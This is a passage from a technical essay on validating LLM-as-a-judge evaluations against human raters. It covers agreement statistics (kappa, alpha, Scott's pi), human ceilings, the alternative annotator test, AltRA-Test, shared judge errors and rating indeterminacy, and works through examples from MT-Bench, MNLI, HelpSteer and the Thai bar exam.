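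Turning off sampling removed this variation but didn't make the judges more accurate. On SummaC, a collection of six datasets for testing whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy averaged 79.4% per run with sampling and was 79.2% without it. A majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6%. The other two models showed the same pattern, so a team with the budget for three runs would do better to take a majority vote than to turn off sampling.

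### A human score that includes the human's own vote

Haldar and Hockenmaier also measured agreement among people on MT-Bench. They report an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478, and conclude that accuracy is misleading because it doesn't correct for chance. But chance explains only part of the gap between the two figures, as with kappa deflation.

Haldar and Hockenmaier define accuracy as agreement with the majority of human votes. They don't specify how they treated ties, but they almost certainly kept them. GPT-4's accuracy in their table was 0.671, and Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched the human majority 67–68% of the time with ties included and 85% without. Haldar and Hockenmaier's human figure also fits the 81–83% that Zheng and colleagues found when they compared individual people with the majority, ties included.

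As with the designers in *TASTE*, each person's own vote counts towards the majority and raises the human accuracy figure. Only two people voted on 599 of the 761 comparisons. If they agreed, both matched the majority. If they disagreed, there was no majority, and each would get half credit under Zheng and colleagues' rule. Two people who agree 65% of the time would each have an accuracy of 82.5%.

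About half of the fall from 0.827 to 0.478 therefore comes from removing each person's own vote, which lowers the figure to about 0.65, and the other half comes from correcting for chance. Two people who chose at random among the three labels would have an accuracy of 67% on this measure, as high as GPT-4's.

The judges have no vote in the majority they are scored against, so alpha compares them with people more fairly than accuracy does. Qwen 3 was 11 points behind people in accuracy (0.719 against 0.827) but only five points behind in alpha (0.426 against 0.478).

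### Twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* tested 11 models on more than 70,000 labeled items from 20 datasets. On categorical labels, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both had an average kappa of 0.28, but GPT-4o's kappas ranged from −0.24 to 0.84. With a range that wide, the average is almost useless for predicting how the model would do on a new task.

Even within one dataset, the gap between two judges can vary. In LLMBar, judges choose which of two answers better follows an instruction. On the natural examples, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 and Mixtral 8x22B had 0.72. On the adversarial examples, these fell to 0.58 and 0.20. A team that tested only on the natural examples would conclude that the two judges were fairly similar.

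The study estimated an upper bound for some datasets by comparing individual raters' labels with the combined labels of all raters. The table shows GPT-4o's scores as a share of that bound.

| Dataset | Statistic | GPT-4o | Human bound | Share of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (factual consistency) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 | 97% |
| Topical Chat (dialogue) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 | 9% |
| DICES-990 (safety of conversations) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 | below zero |
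| English–German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Chinese–English translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.54 | 0.62 | 87% |
| Recipe generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 | 120% |

GPT-4o has a higher correlation on English–German than on Chinese–English, but it comes closer to the human bound on Chinese–English, where people agreed less. A buyer choosing which language pair to automate could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two columns. The shares of the human bound are only rough guides, because the recipe score shows that the bound isn't a true ceiling, for the reasons given earlier.

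Noisy human labels don't explain most of the variation. On Topical Chat, people matched the combined labels with a kappa of 0.58, while GPT-4o was barely above chance. On DICES-990, all six models with the highest rates of valid responses had negative kappas. The study attributes this partly to safety training, which can make models refuse to judge sensitive material. But it replaced invalid responses with randomly chosen labels, which would pull kappa towards zero, not below it. Consistently negative scores suggest a systematic difference, such as models and people applying the safety labels in opposite ways.

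All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text. This is a concern for anyone who uses judges to evaluate other models, although the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different questions. On graded labels, the models also matched non-experts better than experts.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also found a large gap between human experts and non-experts. In SummEval, both groups scored the same news summaries. Experts agreed with each other on factual consistency at an alpha of 0.798, and crowdworkers agreed with each other at about 0.5 on every criterion. Alpha between the two groups never exceeded 0.247. A judge's agreement score on the same summaries can therefore vary widely depending on which group supplied the labels.

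### Matching labels and ranking models

A dataset on which people almost always agree makes it easier to see a judge's own errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models, which they call exam-takers, answer 400 trivia questions. People marked each answer correct or incorrect, and individual annotators matched the majority label with a Scott's pi of 0.96. The 13 judges were 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules.

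Most of the judges had similar percent agreement but clearly different pi scores. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. A rule that accepted only exact matches with a reference answer was 26 points behind human agreement in percent agreement and 64 points behind in pi. The best judges had a pi in the high 0.80s. All these models are now old, so the results are more useful as evidence about the statistics than about current judges.

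Thakur and colleagues also warn that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give an exam-taker a score more than 10 points away from the human one. That can't happen if both figures describe the same exam-taker, because disagreeing with people on fewer than 10% of answers shifts the score by less than 10 points, even if every error goes in the same direction. The warning makes sense only if the 90% is an average over several exam-takers, since a judge can be much worse on one exam-taker than on the rest. When pi was above 0.80, the judges' scores were within about five points of the human ones.

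Pi did not reliably show how well judges ranked the exam-takers. A rule that accepted any answer containing a reference answer had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, with a pi of 0.66, reached 0.98. Both ranked the exam-takers as well as GPT-4 Turbo, whose pi was far higher, because each one's errors affected the exam-takers similarly.

Rankings are also easier to get right when the models are far apart. *EUDAIMONIA* ranked 26 models, whose violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, by how often they broke its rules for social behavior. Replacing the judge with either of two others hardly changed the ranking (correlation of at least 0.96). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all three judges share.

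Agreement among judges can also change when the task stays the same. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges graded how well AI agents used software tools. When the judges saw the correct answer, pairs of them agreed 79.1% of the time, and their average kappa was 0.419. Without the correct answer, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.559. These averages imply that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 64% to 83%, which fits the paper's explanation that the prompt led judges to give a narrower range of verdicts. Kappa corrected for part of this effect but still rose, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that the judges agree better without the correct answer.

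### Published agreement between people

Human-human agreement is the natural point of comparison for all these scores, but published figures for it vary at least as much as the judges' scores do. The table lists figures for several preference and expert-graded datasets. The MT-Bench kappas assume that each label is used equally often, and the HelpSteer and MultiPref figures are quadratically weighted kappas.

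| Dataset | Labels | Ties and filtering | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better answer, or tie | Ties kept | 63–67%, kappa about 0.45–0.50 |
| MT-Bench | Better answer, or tie | Ties dropped | 81–82%, kappa about 0.62–0.64 |
| MT-Bench | Better answer, or tie | Tie ranked between the two answers | Alpha 0.478 |
| MultiPref | Graded preference | All four annotators | 0.268 |
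| HelpSteer2 | Preference derived from two scores | All 3–5 annotators | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | Before quality checks | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | After quality checks | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded preference | Three most similar labels, wide splits removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded preference | As above, with neutral pairs also removed | 0.878 |
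| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded preference | Final dataset of 40,476 samples | 0.890 |
| SummEval | Experts' scores from 1 to 5 | Scores compared as ranks | Alpha 0.398 (relevance) to 0.798 (consistency) |
| HealthBench | Criterion met or unmet | No tie option | No split on 77.5% of cases |

The HelpSteer rows show how much agreement depends on data processing. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used each annotator's scores to infer which of two responses they preferred, and found agreement of only 0.389. Part of that drop is expected, because the difference between two noisy scores is usually noisier than either score.

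*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators directly for a preference and its strength. It then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs on which those labels were still far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. This filtering can be sensible for building training data, but the resulting kappa no longer measures how well people agree. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give a kappa of 1.

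Removing neutral pairs raised the figure again, to 0.878. Quadratic weights make such a rise more likely, because the remaining preferences are further apart on the scale, which increases the disagreement expected by chance. The 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is comparable with 0.843 or 0.878 only if the same filters produced it. The 0.890 also doesn't show that people rarely disagree about such pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HelpSteer3, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref among the datasets in which a substantial share of comparisons receive split votes.

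Few of the rows can be compared directly. The most comparable pair is MultiPref's 0.268 and HelpSteer2's 0.389, because *Diverging Preferences* calculated both with the same weights and without first selecting the annotators who agreed. But MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored them separately. The two helpfulness rows show what the quality checks changed, and the first two MT-Bench rows show the effect of dropping ties. The HealthBench figure needs a chance correction before it can be compared with a kappa. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so if two physicians marked each case, their kappa would be about 0.36.

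Judges also need a higher kappa to match human agreement on datasets where people agree more with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items with three human annotations each, and people agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.801. GPT-4.5 scored 0.806, about the same as a person. On MT-Bench with ties included, a judge could match human-human agreement with a kappa of less than 0.51.

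## Does matching human agreement show that a judge is as good as a person?

The usual argument for replacing human raters with a judge is that a judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other seems to rate as well as a person and costs far less. GPT-4 seemed to meet this standard on MT-Bench.

Matching human agreement can show that a judge is as good as a person. If all the raters' errors are independent, a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other must follow their shared judgement about as closely as a typical person does. But judge-human and human-human agreement must be calculated in the same way, and the conclusion does not hold if the judge makes the same errors as people.

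### Clear items and disputed items

Elangovan and colleagues tested the argument on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Five people labeled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled each pair 20 times, and its most frequent label counted as its verdict. The table shows the results for one of the dataset's two parts.

| Human labels | Share of pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
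|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge looks slightly better than a person overall, much better on disputed pairs, and clearly worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that parity is largely an illusion created by noisy human labels. They argue that a judge that approximated the human majority would match it almost perfectly when people are unanimous.

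One objection is that the grouping itself determines the human scores. Selecting pairs on which all five people agree makes their alpha 1.00. When four of the five agree, six of the ten pairs of people match, so alpha is about 0.40 if the three labels are equally common. No judge could beat the human alpha of 1.00 on the first group, while even a mediocre judge could beat 0.04 on the last.

The last two columns also aren't directly comparable, because the human figure compares single people while the judge's figure compares two majority labels. The published results are detailed enough to estimate how often the judge would match a single person. When four people agree, for instance, the judge gives their label 78% of the time, and a randomly chosen person gave it 80% of the time. Over all pairs, the judge's alpha with one person is roughly 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 between two people.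 On a like-for-like comparison, the judge therefore never agreed with a person as well as two people agreed with each other.

The choice of reference had a similar effect on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries. On the summaries whose relevance people disagreed about most, ratings from the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.32 with the median human rating but 0.16 with one person's ratings.

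A fairer way to separate clear items from disputed ones is to hold out one of the five people and group the items by the other four people's labels. The evaluator then scores both the judge and the held-out person against the majority of those four. The table shows the results implied by the published figures for MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset.

| | Held-out person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, other four agree | 92% | 88% |
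| MNLI, other four split three to one | 76% | 74% |
| SNLI, other four agree | 91% | 80% |
| SNLI, other four split three to one | 79% | 73% |

The judge's apparent advantage on disputed pairs disappears, as does much of its shortfall on clear MNLI pairs. The judge is slightly worse than a person on MNLI and clearly worse on SNLI, although the overall alphas on SNLI are close (0.68 between people and 0.63 for the judge).

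When all five people agreed on a pair, the judge contradicted them 11% of the time in MNLI and 20% in SNLI. Its 20 runs on the unanimous MNLI pairs agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.97, so most of these disagreements were not random slips.

Evaluators who split a dataset this way should report raw agreement as well as alpha, because the split can change the mix of labels. Elangovan and colleagues found 26 MT-Bench comparisons of the models Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which people were unanimous. GPT-4 matched them on 85%, but its alpha was −0.05 because people preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of the comparisons.

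### When random labels look better than people

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a rater that labels at random. They gave each item two synthetic human labels and varied how often the two matched. When the two labels differed on most items, the random rater seemed to agree with the human labels more than those labels agreed with each other.

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, their agreement on that item is zero, but a random label always matches one of them. A random rater matches any given person half the time, so it looks better than a person whenever the two people agree on fewer than half of the items.

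Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so a random judge can match human agreement only on a dataset where people disagree unusually often. An evaluator can easily create such a dataset by using annotator disagreement to select difficult cases. A judge that matches or beats human agreement on that subset may have no skill. On an ordinary dataset, where people agree more often than they would by chance, a random judge would have a kappa near zero and would not match human agreement.

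### A z-score against three people

*Judge's Verdict* turns the parity argument into a formal rule. Three people and 54 judges scored answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 did. The next step used a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the three people − average human-human kappa) / standard deviation of the human-human kappas

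A judge with a z-score between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". The paper puts 23 judges in the first group and four in the second.

This comparison is fairer than the one on MNLI because it compares the judge with individual people, not with their majority. But three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three kappas. If these are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.78 has a z-score of −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a worse judge with a kappa of 0.73 has a z-score of −0.9 and passes.

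One careless annotator can make the test much easier for the judge to pass. That person is in two of the three human pairs, so their mistakes lower the average kappa and usually widen the spread. Labelling more items would make each kappa estimate more precise, but finding out whether these three people are typical of other raters would require more people.

The published z-scores also don't match the stated human baseline of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a z-score of +0.61, even though its kappa of 0.798 is below that baseline. Together, the z-scores imply a baseline of about 0.78 and a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.03. With a baseline of 0.801 and the same spread, only about 11 to 16 of the 27 judges that passed would still pass, and none would be super-consistent.

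Even a correctly calculated z-score above 1 would be hard to interpret. *Judge's Verdict* suggests that a judge with this score may be more reliable than a person or may oversimplify difficult cases, and the z-score can't distinguish these explanations. As the ceiling calculations showed, a judge with less noise than a person should agree with people more than people agree with each other.

### Comparing a judge with a left-out annotator

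Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether a judge represents a group of people as well as its own members do. The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who match the judge and the share who match the left-out person. It then calculates two proportions:

ρ(judge) = share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does

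ρ(person) = share of items on which the person matches the others at least as well as the judge does

Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that person if a significance test supports

ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They repeat the comparison for every annotator, correct for running several tests, and pass the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

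Suppose the judge and the left-out person tie on 70 of 100 items, the person does better on 18 and the judge on 12. Then ρ(judge) is 0.82 and ρ(person) is 0.88. The judge wins with an ε of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006), even though the person matched the others better on more items, but not with an ε of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23). A win therefore means only that the judge is unlikely to be worse than the person by more than ε.

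The value of ε can determine whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values with four models on ten datasets. The models failed on all but one dataset when ε was below 0.05, and passed in nearly every case outside SummEval when it was above 0.3. An evaluator should therefore choose ε before seeing the results, based on how much extra error is acceptable for the project.

None of the six models in the main experiment passed on MT-Bench, even with an ε of 0.2. That contrasts with the dataset's well-known parity result, although the two studies used different models and samples. The human panel also had only three experts, and only about two labeled each item, so leaving one out usually left a single person for comparison.

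Small panels also limit the test. With three annotators, a judge passes if it beats any two of them. When the labels are yes or no and the two remaining annotators disagree, any label matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the left-out annotator always tie, and only items on which the other two agree can show a difference between them.

A large panel doesn't help if each person labels too few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, so the significance test for each annotator had very little power, and the share of annotators the judge beat was uninformative. The paper instead reports the average of ρ(judge), which doesn't depend on those tests.

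The alternative annotator test also has no correction for chance. In SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test on this criterion, with an average ρ(judge) of 0.87 compared with about 0.45 for the other models. Across all four SummEval criteria, its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when scores are lopsided.

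A judge that always gives the majority label provably has a perfect ρ(judge) of 1, whether or not the majority is right.

### Replacing one label in a panel

A newer version of the test works when different people label different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly resample the dataset, draw three human labels per item and replace one with the judge's label. They then compare alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples satisfy

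mixed alpha − human alpha + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) > 0

This allows the judge to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.34. If human alpha is 0.87, as on a set of photo captions rated by experts, the mixed panel's alpha can fall only to about 0.86. The best judge on that set failed because its mixed panel's alpha was 0.85.

The rule is easy to pass when people hardly agree. A random judge agrees with the other two panel members only by chance, so it cuts alpha to about a third. If human alpha is below about 0.13, even that loss is allowed. Sampling error makes the real limit a little stricter, and in simulations random judges began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for datasets where human alpha is at least 0.2.

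A simulation with known correct labels made it possible to check whether the test accepted the right judges. On 200 items, the test passed 98% of judges that were less noisy than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were noisier. Its decisions were better than those of the original alternative annotator test, perhaps because it pools all the labels instead of testing each annotator separately.

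On 20 real datasets, 18 models used as judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Every text judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets, including one about loneliness where human alpha was 0.90. A judge that has reached parity on one task therefore needs to be tested again before it replaces people on another.

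### When judges agree more than experts

Some evaluators rely on agreement among several judges, which is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essay answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders used the same official grading rules and reference answers.

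The three models that the study examined in detail had an average weighted kappa of 0.71 with each other, compared with 0.47 among the examiners. A reader could easily conclude that the models were more reliable graders than the examiners.

Most of the gap came from three answers to one question. Each reached the correct conclusion but didn't name the decisive section of the law. The rules give 0–1 points to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 to one with good reasoning, but don't cover this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, alpha was 0.79 for the three models and 0.73 for the examiners.

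Of the 26 models, 22 gave the contested answers an average of at least 5 points, close to the more generous examiners. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The models' agreement shows that most of them interpreted the rules in a similar way, but not whether that interpretation was correct. If the exam board later endorsed the strict examiner, the models' kappa with each other would stay the same, but most of their grades on those answers would be wrong.

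Choosing judges for their agreement with a panel can reinforce this pattern. Two of the three examiners were generous, so a model that shared the third's strict reading would match the panel's average less well and probably not be chosen. People can also look like outliers when most of the raters are models. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 29 raters, 26 of them models, by their average correlation with the rest, the three examiners came 22nd, 24th and 27th.

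The estimates are rough because there are only 15 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The pattern on the contested answers is clearer than the size of the overall gap.

### Errors that repeat

Elangovan and colleagues point out that a judge's errors tend to repeat. If other judges make the same errors, a judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still be a poor replacement for a panel.

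Suppose each person and each judge is right on 85% of evenly split yes-or-no items. People's errors are independent of one another and of the judges' errors. The judges all make the same mistake on 10% of items and err independently on the rest.

| | Three people | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa with a person outside the panel | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Kappa within the panel | 0.49 | 0.81 |
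| Accuracy of the majority label | 94% | 89% |

Each judge has reached exact parity with people, and the judges agree with each other far more than people do, but the judges' majority label is less accurate than the people's. With panels of five, the people's majority would be right on 97% of items and the judges' majority on 90%. A panel of these judges could not exceed 90% at any size.

Matching human agreement can justify replacing one person's label with one judge's label, but it does not by itself justify replacing three people with three judges. A team that plans to use a panel of judges should compare the panel's majority label with a human panel's majority label, measuring both against labels from a separate group of people.

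Choosing judges from different developers can help if their errors depend on the developer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a panel of judges from three providers to score translations and validates the panel against professional annotators. But variety doesn't guarantee independent errors. The models that read the Thai exam rules generously came from many developers and varied widely in size and price.

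Errors that judges share with people are harder to find because they count as agreement. Neither *Judge's Verdict* nor the alternative annotator test can detect them, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their version. When they simulated a bias shared by people and judges, their test still rejected judges that were noisier than people, but it was detecting the judges' additional errors rather than the shared bias.

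Finding shared errors requires correct labels from another source. Omar and colleagues had such labels for CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs on which the average annotator was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test on a task where people are usually right, but most preference and safety datasets have no independent correct labels.

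An evaluator can sometimes create them by deliberately weakening one answer in each pair, as the study of displayed citations did.

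## What if people disagree for good reasons?

If an answer was deliberately weakened, it is plainly worse, so the comparison has a correct label. Many preference and safety questions have no single correct answer, but kappa, alpha and the ceilings derived from them still count every mismatch between two people as error. When people disagree for good reasons, these scores understate the quality of their labels, and a judge can lose points for a reasonable answer.

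### Sources of disagreement other than error

Unclear instructions are the easiest source of disagreement to fix. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

Suppose annotators must mark every response that contains a stereotype. A fifth of the responses contain a demeaning generalisation about a group, another 30% contain a harmless one such as "Germans are punctual", and the rest contain neither. Half of the annotators mark only the demeaning ones, and the other half mark both kinds. Two annotators with the same reading of "stereotype" always agree, while two with different readings agree on 70% of responses. Average agreement is 85% and alpha is 0.67. This looks like moderately noisy labelling, even though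 nobody made a mistake. Adding annotators would not raise alpha, but a sentence in the instructions saying whether harmless generalisations count could raise it to 1. The Thai bar examiners had a similar problem when their grading rules didn't cover answers that left out the decisive section of the law.

Some items have more than one reasonable answer even when the instructions are clear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a 2025 preprint by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of raters who reasonably disagree about how helpful an output is because of its length. If a chatbot answers a question about wine stains with two pages of advice, a single annotator might consider both "helpful" and "unhelpful" defensible, depending on how much time the user has. Two annotators with the same opinion can then give different labels.

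Disagreement can also come from groups with different values. Religious and non-religious annotators may disagree about whether a joke about religion is offensive, even though both understand the question. If 60% of annotators belong to one group and the groups disagree about a joke, the majority label from three randomly chosen annotators will follow the larger group 65% of the time and the smaller group 35% of the time, depending only on who was chosen.

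### Two cities that disagree about contentment

Wong and colleagues analysed the emotion labels that raters in three cities gave to faces. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 among raters in Mexico City and 0.64 among raters in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. Wong and colleagues attribute the negative value to estimation error, so agreement between the cities was about the level expected by chance, even though raters within each city largely agreed on which faces showed contentment.

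A ceiling from one city therefore doesn't apply to the other. A predictor that captured everything Mexico City's raters have in common could reach a kappa of about 0.67 with one of them (the square root of 0.45), but only about zero with a rater in Kuala Lumpur.

Pooling the raters would make this difference look like noise. If a team drew equal numbers of raters from the two cities, half of all pairs would contain one rater from each. Assuming similar label frequencies, the pooled kappa would be about 0.27 and the estimated ceiling 0.52, so contentment would seem hard to recognise. A judge that perfectly followed Kuala Lumpur's shared view would have a kappa of 0.80 there and 0 in Mexico City. Its average of 0.40 would normalise to a respectable 0.77, although the judge would be useless in Mexico City.

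Carelessness can't explain the result, because careless raters would also disagree with others in their own city. Kuala Lumpur's raters differed from the others on only some emotions. For "sadness", kappa between each pair of cities was 0.47 to 0.50, almost as high as within Mexico City (0.51) and Budapest (0.52).

It is less clear that the cities differ in their values. Raters may see different things in the same face, apply the word "contentment" differently, or follow a local labelling habit. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.75 within Kuala Lumpur but very low within the other two cities. Wong and colleagues warn that when crowdworkers agree with each other much more than trusted annotators do, the cause may be collusion or oversimplified guidelines. A researcher can use kappa to detect that two groups differ, but would have to question the raters to find out why.

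### One answer or every reasonable answer

Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking each rater for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. A rater can then answer a yes-or-no question with "yes", "no" or both.

Forced choice can favour the wrong judge if people and judges pick different labels when they accept both as reasonable. In the invented example below, people and two judges rate a comment for toxicity, and each judge rates it many times. People who accept both labels pick "not toxic" when they must choose one. Judge A accepts both labels as often as people do, but picks "toxic" when it must choose. Judge B never accepts both.

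| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Picks "toxic" under forced choice | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Under forced choice, most people choose "not toxic", so judge B appears right and judge A appears wrong. With response sets, judge A matches people's answers exactly, while judge B underestimates how many people would accept "toxic". If a team hides comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, only judge A makes the right decision.

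Guerdan and colleagues first tested five commercial models as toxicity judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The judge selected using the usual validation measures performed clearly worse than the best one available. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the paper, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method.

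Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on two practical jobs. The first was deciding which outputs to suppress, where a good judge makes the same decisions as people. The second was estimating the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity, where a good judge's estimate is close to people's. For each agreement measure, including accuracy, kappa and alpha, they picked the judge with the best score and measured how much worse it did than the best judge for the job.

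To describe how raters settle their doubts, they estimated the share of negative forced choices for which the rater would also have accepted the positive label. In the table above, this share is one third for people, because 20 of the 60 who picked "not toxic" also accepted "toxic". In the preprint, the share ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models judging the fluency of summaries. Two judges with the same opinion of a summary could therefore give different forced-choice labels.

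The error added by choosing the wrong judge varied by task. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On the SNLI sentence pairs, the judge with the highest kappa was also the best at estimating shares, so forced choice did no harm there.

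The size of these losses is uncertain because Guerdan and colleagues had response sets from the models but not from people. They reconstructed the human response sets by trying different values for the share described above, all from the range they had estimated for the models. Nobody knows whether people fall within that range on these tasks. The reconstruction also assumes that everyone torn between the same labels on an item is equally likely to pick each one, which could be wrong if groups have different habits.

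The results also depend on accepting response sets as the standard. A team might want to hide only comments that most people would call toxic if they had to choose. For that team, forced choice measures the right thing, and judge B is the better judge in the example.

Raters don't have to give response sets for every item, however. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how forced choices relate to response sets, and that using this estimate to select judges worked almost as well as using complete response sets. Where possible, they recommend simply adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it.

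### Comparing whole distributions

An evaluator who has only forced-choice ratings can still keep the full split of answers instead of reducing it to a majority label. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two such splits differ. Let P be the share of people who choose each label, Q the share of a judge's repeated verdicts that go to each label, and M the average of P and Q. The divergence is

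JS = ½ × Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the labels and a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two splits are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

Suppose 60% of people call a response helpful and 40% call it unhelpful. Two judges each assess it many times. The varied judge answers "helpful" in 60% of its runs, and the constant judge answers "helpful" every time. For the constant judge, P is (0.6, 0.4), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.8, 0.2). The two sums are 0.15 and 0.32, and the divergence is their average, 0.24.

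| | Varied judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent verdict matches the majority label | Yes | Yes |
| One verdict matches one person | 52% | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | 0 | 0.24 |

On a dataset of such responses, both judges would have an accuracy of 100% if the evaluator compared each judge's most frequent verdict on each response with the majority label. If the evaluator instead compared a single verdict with one person's label, the constant judge would score higher, even though the varied judge agrees with people exactly as often as they agree with each other.

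The constant judge is enough for a team that needs only one verdict per response. Estimating how many users would be dissatisfied requires the varied judge, because the constant judge's verdicts don't show the dissatisfied 40%. The team can also get a single verdict from the varied judge by taking its most frequent one.

Distributional measures need many raters per item, because the split among a few people is a poor estimate of the split in the population. With only three raters per response, the varied judge has an average divergence of 0.09 from their ratings, even though it matches the population perfectly. The average falls to 0.05 with five raters and below 0.01 with fifty. A judge's divergence can therefore differ between two datasets just because one has more raters per item. Results for individual items can be very misleading. All three raters will choose "helpful" 22% of the time,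 and the constant judge then looks better, with a divergence of 0 against the varied judge's 0.24.

For evaluators who have only forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence in their code repository, but their preprint favours Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human split to the judge's, Σ P log(P / Q). Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if a judge never gives a label that some people chose, as with the constant judge. Neither measure can recover the information that forced choice omits. In the toxicity example, judge B has a divergence of 0 from people's forced choices on both measures, although it accepts "toxic" less often than they do.

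### Do preference ratings form clusters?

A reward model usually gives each answer a single score. That score summarizes people's ratings reasonably well if the ratings scatter around a common value, but poorly if people form separate camps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such camps in two datasets with repeated human ratings.

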